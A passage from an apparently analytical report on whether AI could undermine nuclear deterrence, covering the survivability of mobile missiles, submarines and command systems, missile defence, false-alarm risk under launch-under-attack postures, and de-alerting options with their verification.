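A truck that has been spotted can still drive away while the warhead is in flight. Press notes that US nuclear missiles generally receive no outside guidance, partly because an enemy could corrupt the signal, so they cannot follow a moving target. If a truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour and the warhead lands 30 minutes after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead can destroy a truck anywhere in an area of 30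 square kilometres, the attacker needs more than 90 warheads for a single truck. If the warhead lands ten minutes after the sighting, about ten are enough.

Real trucks keep mostly to roads, so an attacker would need fewer warheads than these numbers suggest, but the pattern holds. Software that analyzes images instantly removes one delay, but the missile's flight time remains. If the trucks drive 50% faster, the attacker needs more than twice as many warheads.

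The defender has other cheap options. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. A state with 100 real trucks and 300 convincing decoys forces the attacker to aim at 400 vehicles. AI could improve such deception, for instance by inserting false images into a satellite feed, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

This all assumes that the trucks are on the road. In an earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep them in garrisons at fixed locations in peacetime. An attacker striking by surprise would therefore not need to search for them.

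### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals. Searchers depend mainly on sound, but the sea distorts it, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another.

States keep few missile submarines at sea, so numbers protect them less than they protect silos. Suppose four submarines are on patrol and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all four 6 per cent of the time. If the chance rose to 97 per cent for each submarine, it would destroy all four about nine times in ten. Winter-Levy estimates that each submarine that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads.

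Pimpale describes a way to find submarines that starts with satellites. In certain conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar can detect, and some lasers can detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would then have to follow each one. AI would make the drones more independent and combine faint signals from many sensors.

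Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, disagrees. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar data would improve detection. He calls that improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Winter-Levy cites a similar judgement from Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, that these submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. These two studies deserve more weight on submarines than Pimpale's essay because both focus on the problem, while he relies on satellite constellations that nobody has built. They are less useful for judging whether AI research will produce a kind of sensor no one has thought of yet.

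The worry that AI could find missile submarines has some historical support. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Submarines have since become much quieter, and Russia and China can keep theirs in home waters, where their own sensors and ships protect them. Searchers would also have to deal with jamming and decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

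### Bombers and command systems

Bombers on the ground are easy to find and destroy. They survive by taking off before an attack arrives, and commanders can call them back, unlike missiles. AI does little to change bombers' vulnerability on the ground. Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, with weapons smuggled deep into Russia, showed that attackers can threaten bombers without advanced sensors.

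Command systems worry analysts more because they link all the other forces. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate parts in the American system, and the Modern War Institute essay gives more than 250. These parts include warning satellites, radars, bunkers, aircraft and radio stations. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, and command aircraft are hard to track beyond the horizon.

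Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to get around these protections. An intruder could blind the warning sensors or delay the order to fire, and even a short delay would give the attacker time to destroy more launchers. Pimpale considers an outright takeover unlikely, but he cites Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is good at finding software flaws, as a sign that attackers could confuse warning systems or make leaders doubt them.

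Winter-Levy sees several obstacles. Governments guard these networks more closely than almost any others, keep backups on different software, and will use AI to defend them. An intruder would need to stay inside for a long time, and if discovered, the intrusion could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The intruder also could not test its tools on the real network, and a replica would be only as accurate as the intruder's knowledge of a secret system.

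Retaliation may not need a working command system. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to allow retaliation after its leaders had died, and Russia has reportedly kept it. But *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, from the Nautilus Institute, describes a worrying trend in which several nuclear-armed states have adopted doctrines that place greater demands on their command systems. As a result, it would take less damage to those systems to push these states to escalate.

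### Missile defence

An attacker that can shoot down some missiles doesn't have to destroy every launcher. Pimpale calls missile defence the part that makes his scenario viable. The American system now has 44 interceptors, and he gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If five single-warhead missiles survived an American attack, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each and have about a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five. The 44 interceptors would make almost no difference against a full Russian attack.

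Decoys make even five missiles hard to stop. If each missile releases nine decoys that the defence can't tell from the warhead, the defence has 44 interceptors for 50 objects, and its chance of stopping all five warheads falls to about 3 per cent. AI could help to separate decoys from warheads, but rivals have good reason to hide what their decoys look like and could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data. The 99 per cent figure also assumes that interceptors fail independently, which would be false if they shared a design flaw.

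Other trends favour the defence. New naval radars are, according to Press, about 35 times more sensitive, so a few ships can protect a much larger area. The ships can also fire, check the result and fire again. Press does not expect any defence to become impenetrable.

Pimpale describes Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme, as a pursuit of space-based interceptors, an idea the United States dropped after the 1980s because of its cost. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, so only a small fraction would be near a given launch site at any moment. His longer essay suggests the system would need about 100,000 of them, which he thinks AI could make affordable. Winter-Levy is doubtful. He estimates that the defence under discussion in Washington would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and thinks it might stop North Korea's arsenal but certainly not Russia's.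 Nuclear torpedoes, such as Russia's planned Poseidon, or smuggled bombs could bypass even a perfect missile shield.

### Whether a large AI lead would be enough

The idea that technology could end mutual deterrence predates current AI systems. A secret US government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press had questioned the permanence of deterrence for more than a decade before their 2017 article. They see deterrence as something states must keep working to preserve, and conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

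Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI will help an attacker with nearly every task, but they expect deterrence to survive because the attacker has to get everything right at once. It must strike silos, trucks and submarines within minutes, without having rehearsed against the real targets, while the defender can upset the plan with decoys or faster trucks. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Leaders might hold back even if they believed it, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons and did not attack the Soviet Union.

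Pimpale considers much the same obstacles and treats them as a problem of cost. Launching a missile has always been cheaper than stopping one. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leading country could build satellites and interceptors far more cheaply while its rival's costs stayed the same. He sets the scenario in the mid-2030s, considers only the United States and China capable of it, and estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival.

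His numbers favour defence less than they seem to. He expects costs to fall about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. His example of a winning defence has interceptors at $100,000, a hundredfold fall. The accounts of the two rocket companies he uses also suggest smaller savings. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so removing all of it would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from production, which involves materials and physical labour as well as office work. He argues that components are also cheaper to make than their prices suggest. That may be true, but he has not shown that the savings reach tenfold. A much richer country could still win at an unfavourable cost ratio by outspending its rival.

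The most important disagreement is about speed. Pimpale thinks a state with better AI can answer each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent the next. Winter-Levy also considers speed critical, and concedes that if AI advances faster than other states can adapt, their forces will be vulnerable at times. He is optimistic because many countermeasures need little technology. For example, covering a road with netting takes less time than putting thousands of satellites into orbit.

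A state could use its own forces to test who is right. It could order its missile submarines to use every available countermeasure while its AI-equipped trackers hunted them for a year. If the trackers still followed every submarine after the crews had months to adapt, the strongest argument that nuclear forces can survive would no longer hold. Pimpale's scenario would fail at its hardest step if the crews escaped again after each improvement in tracking. The same test would work with missile trucks and decoys.

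Governments would keep the results secret, so outsiders will have to watch for other evidence. Pimpale says the United States will launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Researchers could then check whether such radar detects submerged submarines at the depths and speeds of a real patrol, or only in the special conditions he mentions. They could also compare the price of an interceptor with that of a decoy, and watch for thousands of interceptors appearing in orbit. Better software for analysing data that a state already collects would not be visible in these ways, which worries Winter-Levy because rivals might not know they needed to respond.

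On present evidence, a disarming attack on Russia or the United States looks very unlikely in the next ten years. Smaller arsenals and those kept mostly in garrison are more vulnerable. A large, hidden AI lead would make this forecast much less reliable.

### Changes of posture before any breakthrough

Fear of a disarming attack can do damage long before anyone can carry one out. Geist and Lohn (2018) argue in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation study based on workshops with experts, that AI could weaken strategic stability by 2040 even with modest technical progress, partly because of how adversaries might perceive it (abstract reprinted by OODA Loop). According to RAND's announcement, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), AI-controlled doomsday machines are unlikely, and the danger is people taking greater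 risks. Geist and Lohn also thought AI could improve stability by giving governments more accurate intelligence.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) collects signs that such fears are spreading. Scholars at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile missiles. In 2024, a report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that the United States should consider missiles on trucks because AI and new sensors might expose its submarines. Analysts usually regard these submarines as the safest nuclear force, so the report shows how far beliefs can exceed the evidence. Analysts also link Pakistan's work on missiles with several warheads partly to India's missile defences, which incorporate AI.

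None of this proves that AI has already changed a state's forces. Governments modernise their arsenals for many reasons, and most of the evidence comes from analysts' writing rather than leaders' decisions. But if states doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, their likely reactions include building more missiles, planning to launch earlier and letting junior commanders fire without an order from national leaders. Winter-Levy points out that even driving mobile launchers faster makes accidents more likely. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that Golden Dome could persuade rivals to automate retaliation. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

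Reactions like these are why the worked example included a middle case with triple the yearly risk.

### What a non-decisive advantage means in numbers

An advantage is non-decisive if the attacker must still expect unacceptable retaliation. The table again uses the force of 100 launchers with one warhead each and adds a missile defence. All outcomes are independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead lands if the defence stops half | Chance that no warhead lands if the defence stops nine in ten |
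|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |

What counts as unacceptable damage is a political judgement. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises their view as being that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. Most academics agree that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. But US policy has long followed the principle that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty, and that limiting the damage is worth considerable effort.

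If an attack destroys 95 per cent of the launchers and a defence stops half of the remaining missiles, 2.5 warheads land on average. A leader who refuses to lose a single city would see an 8 per cent chance of success, while one willing to accept up to five warheads landing would see a chance of about 96 per cent. The same capability is therefore decisive for the second leader but not the first, and a rival cannot be sure which kind of leader it faces.

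A leader who would accept no more than a 1 per cent risk of any warhead landing needs the conditions in the bottom right corner of the table, where the attack destroys 99.9 per cent of the launchers and the defence stops nine in ten of the remaining warheads. For such a leader, anything less falls in the middle case.

Averages can mislead when attacks on separate missiles succeed or fail together. If they all depend on one breakthrough, the attacker might have an 80 per cent chance of destroying all 100 missiles and a 20 per cent chance of destroying none. In the second case, ten missiles would land even if the defence stopped nine in ten. If one submarine with 200 warheads also survived, 20 of its warheads would get through the same defence.

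## Giving up launch under attack

Launch under attack protects silo missiles by firing them before an attack lands, but it leaves a leader only minutes to decide on nuclear war.

### From detection to impact

A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a leading critic of quick launch, worked out how the United States would use that time.

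| Minutes after Russian launch | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | A satellite picks up the heat of the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Assessment | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | Conference | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | Briefing | The head of US Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
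| 10–17 | Decision | Ground radars pick up the missiles while the president deliberates |
| 17–20 | Order | The president chooses and proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order to the crews |
| 20–22 | Preparation | Crews check the order, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Launch | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Impact | Russian warheads begin to explode |

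This leaves the president at most seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Both figures are outsiders' reconstructions, but even seven minutes is very little time to decide on an order that nobody can take back.

The president may get little help with the decision. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff should join the call, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). But Blair notes that senior advisers have sometimes failed to get on the line in time, and they only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president also has to worry about being killed before deciding, because getting a valid order from a successor would be very hard, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out.

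An attack from submarines near the coast would leave less time. Missiles on the ten-minute trajectories that Pimpale describes would land as Strategic Command's briefing ended.

The rest of the US arsenal does not depend on this deadline. In Blair's timeline, submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours later. These forces still need someone to send them an order, but only the silo missiles need it before impact.

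### Who keeps the option

The United States adopted a launch-under-attack posture in 1979, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Some analysts distinguish launch under attack from launch on warning by the evidence each requires, which affects the risk from false alarms.

Russia probably keeps the option too. No definitive record of its policy is public, but the National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified documents, thinks that Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest a policy of launching on warning. Soviet planners at first thought this impossible because their warning systems were too poor, but Blair argued that it became central as those systems improved. Russia also has more to lose than the United States by waiting, since more of its warheads are on land-based missiles, some of which carry several each.

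China also seems to be moving toward launch under attack. The US Defense Department calls the posture it expects from China "early warning counterstrike". China's new warning satellites and radars would let it fire missiles from some 300 recently built silos before an attack landed. But it still stores nearly all of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could launch few armed missiles in time. Chinese warning crews also have much less experience with false alarms than American or Russian crews.

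Britain and France have no missiles in silos, and rely mainly on submarines to retaliate.

### What a state would remove

Chambers, Warden and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, wrote *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019) for the US Congress. They describe three ways to move away from prompt launch. A government could change its policy privately, change it publicly, or physically alter the weapons so that crews could not fire them for a time, which is called de-alerting.

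In a thorough change of policy, planners would delete the options that fire land-based missiles between detection and impact. Strategic Command would stop offering these options in the emergency briefing, and would use the time to get the president to safety, send bombers into the air and make sure that a successor could give orders. Crews would stop rehearsing launch on warning, which Blair recalled practising a hundred times while he served in a missile silo between 1972 and 1974. The missiles would stay in their silos, with warheads on top and crews on duty.

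A state can do all this without a rival's agreement and without building anything. It still takes time, because officials have to turn presidential guidance into military guidance and then into detailed plans. President Joe Biden reportedly issued new nuclear employment guidance in April 2024, and the Defense Department had not yet implemented it when the department reported to Congress that November. A year is a reasonable guess for how long the change would take.

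Rivals could hardly verify that a state had given up launch under attack, because its silos and alert level would look the same and its plans would stay secret. This limits how much the measure can calm an opponent. But its main benefit is that the state will not start a war over its own false alarm, which does not depend on rivals believing the policy has changed. An opponent who suspects that the option still exists will also hesitate to attack the silos, so a quiet renunciation gives up little deterrence.

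The measure's main weakness is that a frightened government could quietly restore the option in a crisis. A president could also order an improvised launch, though crews who had not trained for one would be slower and would probably make more mistakes.

### How often a false alarm could start a war

On 9 November 1979, a training tape running on a live computer showed American warning officers a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. Both times, officers checked other sensors, which showed no missiles.

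In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the United States would not start a war with so few and decided not to report an attack (Messmer 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). In January 1995 Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *New Paper* counts this as a time when inadvertent war came close. That may be too strong, because Russia had little reason to expect an attack in 1995. None of the four alarms happened during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders would have been more likely to believe them.

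The risk can be written as a product:

yearly risk = serious false alarms a year × chance that leaders believe one and launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fuller version of this model. Their data on alarms come from the United States between 1977 and 1983. In those seven years, officers held nearly 1,000 conferences to check a possible attack indicated by one kind of sensor. They held a more serious conference six times, or about 0.86 times a year, when a second kind of sensor seemed to confirm the attack. If the Soviet Union had the same rate, the two countries together had about 1.7 serious false alarms a year.

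Nobody knows the chance that leaders would act on such an alarm. The table shows, for three possible values of that chance, how likely it is that no launch would have happened in the 47 years since 1979 if alarms had continued at the same rate.

| Chance that leaders act on a serious false alarm | Yearly risk, both countries | Chance of no launch in 47 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.017% | 99% |
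| 1 in 1,000 | 0.17% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7% | 44% |

The absence of any such launch is therefore very weak evidence about which value is right. Expert opinion favours lower values. The median estimate in the survey by Williams and colleagues implies a yearly risk of about 0.25 per cent for all nuclear catastrophes combined. If that is right, and such a launch would nearly always be catastrophic, the chance that leaders act on an alarm must be below about 1 in 700.

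Barrett and colleagues got higher figures. Their median estimate for a US or Russian launch in response to a false alarm was 0.9 per cent a year and their mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The top of the range fits poorly with the historical record, since at 7 per cent a year the chance of no launch since 1979 would be about 3 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues' method tends to push the estimates up. Because no leader has launched on a false alarm, they started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updated on the few known cases. If leaders had received ten alarms and never launched, this method would put the average chance of a launch on the next one at 1 in 12. They accept that they probably overestimated some probabilities, but their model also leaves out many ways the system could fail. They recommend paying more attention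 to the ranges and overall trends than to any single figure.

The most useful result is that half the mean risk came from crises, although Barrett and colleagues took one crisis in 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days, as most likely. When they assumed that leaders never believe an alarm in calm times, the risk fell only by half, to 1 per cent. They also assumed that both countries require evidence from two kinds of sensor in calm periods (launch under attack) but only one kind in a crisis (launch on warning). Routine alarms would therefore matter too in a crisis. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, each country would have about eight of them in three weeks, and officers would have to explain each one before time ran out.

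If a state gives up launch under attack, a false alarm ends when nothing explodes. A leader could still retaliate against the wrong country after a real explosion, such as a terrorist bomb, but in Barrett and colleagues' main results such explosions caused far fewer serious alarms than ordinary errors did.

If only one country gave up the option, that would remove about half of the risk in the table. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.086 percentage points a year, about a third of the 0.25 per cent total. The surveyed experts expected a US decision to end launch on warning to cut the total risk by 20 per cent, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 1,700.

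### The case for keeping it

Defenders of launch under attack say it spoils an attacker's plan. If Russia fired 800 warheads at 400 American silos and the missiles had already launched, it would have gained nothing. Harold Brown, later US defence secretary, argued in 1970 that this prospect would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" choice. Chambers and colleagues agree that a visible ability to fire quickly complicates an adversary's planning. They recommend keeping the option, because giving it up would signal to adversaries and allies that the United States lacked it even in extreme circumstances.

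William Odom, an officer on President Jimmy Carter's White House staff, was an early critic of launch under attack. In a 1979 memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, he argued that the warning systems were not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack. He also thought the launch would hit "empty Soviet silos", and that its explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later. His point about empty silos doesn't apply to missiles the attacker holds back for a second wave.

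A stronger reply is that submarines make the option unnecessary. If two Russian warheads aimed at each silo had a 96 per cent chance of destroying it, about 16 of the 400 missiles would survive, so launching in time would save at most 384 warheads. If half of the US submarine warheads were at sea, about 485 would be available without anyone having to decide before impact. The threat of 384 more would probably not stop an attacker willing to accept 485 nuclear explosions.

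Chambers and colleagues accept part of this. They call American forces highly survivable and say that, with only one warhead on each silo missile, the United States would lose much less by waiting. One of their reasons for not revisiting the question was their assertion that the risk of miscalculation had fallen in the decade before 2019. That is much harder to claim now, with a war in Ukraine and no treaty limiting the largest arsenals.

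The best remaining argument for keeping launch under attack is that submarines can survive an attack and still never receive an order to retaliate. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2024) favours a retaliation-only strategy, and concludes that command links able to survive an attack would then become the top priority, since parts of the network still use 1950s technology. Leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces will feel pressure to launch early, even if written policy rules it out.

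### US guidance since 2013

For decades, American presidents have disowned reliance on launch under attack without removing the option. Ronald Reagan directed that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain. George W. Bush criticised high alert as a candidate but kept the posture as president.

In June 2013 Barack Obama directed the Defense Department to look for further ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*. He reasoned that a surprise disarming attack had become much less likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later* was sceptical of this reasoning.

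The position in 2024 was almost the same. In its *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the Department of Defense told Congress that the country can launch during an attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". Biden instructed the department to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack. He also kept the land-based missiles on daily alert.

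The Trump administration is revising the guidance. Changes that officials previewed in August 2026 would give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). The new guidance may also put less weight on destroying enemy weapons to limit damage, which would remove one reason for firing silo missiles quickly. But the officials said little about strategic forces, and there is no sign yet that they intend to drop launch under attack.

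More reliance on limited strikes could also make false alarms more dangerous, because leaders already at war are more likely to believe them. Elbridge Colby, who is leading the Pentagon's review, told the same conference that he worries most about a regional war in which one side mistakes a military move for preparation for a total attack, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*.

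### Alarms and deciding time when rivals hold powerful AI

In the middle case, AI could shorten the start of the timeline. Software that combines data from many sensors can recognise patterns faster than people, which Messmer thinks could give leaders more time to decide. In Blair's timeline, the briefing begins nine minutes after the Russian launch. If better software and communications cut those nine minutes to five, the president's time to decide would grow from seven to eleven minutes.

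Extra time is valuable. Barrett and colleagues modelled what would happen if one country credibly moved its missile submarines far from the other's coast, so that missiles took longer to arrive. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent a year, and to 0.3 per cent when both countries did so.

AI could also reduce false alarms, but developers have very little data from real nuclear crises to train it on. A system that works well in peacetime might fail in a crisis, when forces move in unusual ways. Better sensors could make leaders more likely to believe a warning. If the number of serious false alarms halved but leaders became twice as likely to act on each one, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch would not change.

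Faster military operations could use up any time gained. Participants in a 2026 roundtable, which the organisers summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), worried that AI would remove delays that help to calm a crisis. Diplomats use those delays to talk. Opponents might also use AI to plan cyberattacks on missiles before they are launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is increasingly building AI into such "left of launch" operations. An ordinary fault in a warning network could then look like the start of an attack.

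If an opponent can strike within ten minutes, a president would barely have time to order a launch under attack. To keep this option, a government would have to accept evidence from a single sensor, let officers fire without the president, or automate part of the decision. Each would make a launch on a false alarm more likely.

### Human control without time to decide

In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping made a nonbinding agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Messmer suggests extending this commitment to all nuclear-armed states.

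The agreement usefully rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it does not limit the information machines give the person who decides. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that people under stress tend to trust machines too much, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence in 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Participants in the 2026 roundtable said AI was already in some components.

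Suppose software reports with 98 per cent confidence that 200 missiles are incoming, and the president has three minutes to decide. He cannot inspect the data, ask for a second analysis or phone the other leader and wait for a convincing answer. He can approve or refuse a launch, but he has no independent grounds for either. Petrov had such grounds in 1983 because he knew that the system was new and that an attack with five missiles made no sense. A false alarm showing a realistic attack of 200 missiles would have given him much less reason for doubt.

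Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls human control necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on a definition of it. He also urges them to move away from prompt retaliation. Giving up launch under attack would make human control more meaningful, because the president could wait to see whether warheads explode, and no software error can imitate that evidence.

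### When the measure still pays

A state gains from giving up launch under attack if doing so lowers the risk of a mistaken launch by more than it raises the risk of a deliberate attack. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the United States would cut its annual risk of a mistaken launch by about 0.086 percentage points. If the chance of a deliberate attack on its silos were 0.01 per cent a year, giving up the option would have to make an attack nearly ten times as likely to cancel the gain.

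In the middle case, both risks could be higher. Suppose nervous leaders act on one in 300 serious false alarms, and the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.05 per cent a year. Giving up launch under attack would then cut the annual risk by about 0.29 percentage points, and a deliberate attack would have to become nearly seven times as likely to offset that reduction. These figures are illustrative, but such a large increase seems unlikely while submarines remain hidden and can receive orders.

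Leaders may disagree. A government that fears for its submarines will want to keep every other option, including launch under attack. If its submarines really are vulnerable, it may be right, because its silo missiles could be most of what it has left. The evidence suggests that US submarines are a long way from being that vulnerable.

Russia depends more on silos, so the case for giving up launch under attack is weaker there unless Russia keeps more submarines at sea and more missile trucks out of their garrisons. China has a small force and reason to worry about a disarming attack, but it has not yet built its plans and training around early warning. Keeping more of its missile trucks on the move would protect part of its force without requiring Xi to decide within minutes whether to launch.

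## De-alerting nuclear forces

Giving up launch under attack leaves the missiles ready to fire, so a president could still improvise a launch during an alarm. De-alerting removes that possibility because crews would need hours, days or weeks to prepare the weapons, regardless of the war plans.

De-alerting also stops launches that no leader ordered, such as one by a rogue crew, and a rival can verify some forms of it. But it creates a new danger, because a state that wants its weapons ready again in a crisis has to prepare them while its rival watches. In 2015, a commission of military experts from Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, treated the two measures separately. It urged the United States and Russia to drop launch on warning at once and to begin standing down their high-alert forces in phases.

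### Options, delays and verification

Every American missile silo has a safety switch to protect maintenance crews. A worker turns a key and pulls out a pin, which opens an electrical circuit so that a launch command cannot ignite the missile's first-stage motor. Launch officers in a bunker several miles away can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it. *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) proposed keeping all silo-based missiles in this condition.

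To put missiles back on alert after they have been de-alerted with switches in their silos, a team has to enter each silo. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair assumed two teams for every ten missiles. Each team would need an hour to set out, an hour and a half at each silo and about nine minutes to drive to the next. The first missiles would be ready after 2.5 hours and the last after about nine. In 1994, US Strategic Command put the time for a force of 580 missiles at about four days. The time depends mainly on how many teams are available. When President George H. W. Bush took 450 missiles off alert in 1991, crews set the switches within two days.

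| Option | Time to reverse | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean | Minutes | No practical way |
| Delete targets and prompt-launch options | Hours to restore targets, days to restore procedures | Very little to see |
| Set the safety switches in silos | Half a day to four days for the whole force | Visits to a sample of silos, sensors on the access hatches |
| Send submarines to sea without inverters, electronic devices fitted to the launch tubes | About a day | Inspection in port, but not at sea |
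| Disable a missile's power or guidance | Hours to days | Visits, though a hidden backup part is hard to rule out |
| Store warheads in neighbouring silos or submarine tubes | Days to weeks | Joint monitoring of warheads and launchers |
| Store warheads in central depots | Weeks to months | An exact count of every warhead |

Most of these delays are Blair's estimates. The range for disabled parts comes from *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001), a study for Sandia National Laboratories, which designs American nuclear weapons. Ocean targeting, which the United States and Russia agreed to in 1994, barely counts as de-alerting. Strategic Command accepted it because crews could restore the real targets within minutes.

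How hard de-alerting is to verify depends on the weapon as well as the de-alerting option. Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* rates silos as the easiest to monitor, because their locations are already known and a sensor reveals little. A sensor on a missile truck could reveal the truck's location to an attacker. Monitoring submarines at sea without endangering them may be impossible.

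Inspectors could check de-alerting by opening a sample of silos. If a state took the warheads off 400 missiles and secretly put 40 back, inspectors who opened 20 silos at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the state put back only four, the chance would fall to about 19 per cent. Four warheads could do little against 400 silos, but they could destroy an arsenal stored in a handful of central depots. Blair concludes that deeper de-alerting is easier to verify but that mistakes in verifying it matter more.

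A visit to a silo shows only that its safety switch was off that day, and a team could turn it back on in an hour and a half. Karas suggests remote sensors on silo doors to detect crews replacing warheads or parts. To detect crews turning the switches back on, the sensors would have to cover the small hatches that crews climb through.

### The steps of 1991

On 27 September 1991, Bush ordered all American strategic bombers off alert and told the navy to take its shorter-range nuclear weapons off ships and submarines. Eight days later, the Soviet Union announced that it would remove such weapons from its own fleet and keep its bombers off alert and their weapons in depots. Bush had skipped negotiations because he thought they would only keep the weapons in service longer.

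*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), the earlier United Nations study, lists many further steps. NATO lengthened the notice its nuclear-capable aircraft needed from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. In 1998, Britain said that its submarine on patrol would routinely need days of notice before it could fire. Officials had predicted trouble from such steps. Two years before Bush's order, Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that putting naval weapons back on ships in a crisis could send an unintended signal, but he went on to oversee their removal.

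Kristensen and McKinzie correctly say that none of these steps proved destabilizing, but this is limited evidence that de-alerting is safe, because Washington and Moscow were on unusually good terms in the 1990s and no crisis like the one over Cuba tested the arrangement. Many of the weapons were also due to be retired. Karas distinguishes de-alerting from deactivation, in which a state disables a weapon that it plans to scrap. A state has little reason to rush a weapon back into service if it has already decided it does not need it. The bombers and the British submarines are better precedents because they stayed in service.

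### Low alert in Asia

In 2012, Kristensen and McKinzie believed that China, India and Pakistan stored their warheads apart from their missiles. Pakistan told the United Nations in 2001 that the established nuclear powers had no justification for keeping missiles on alert.

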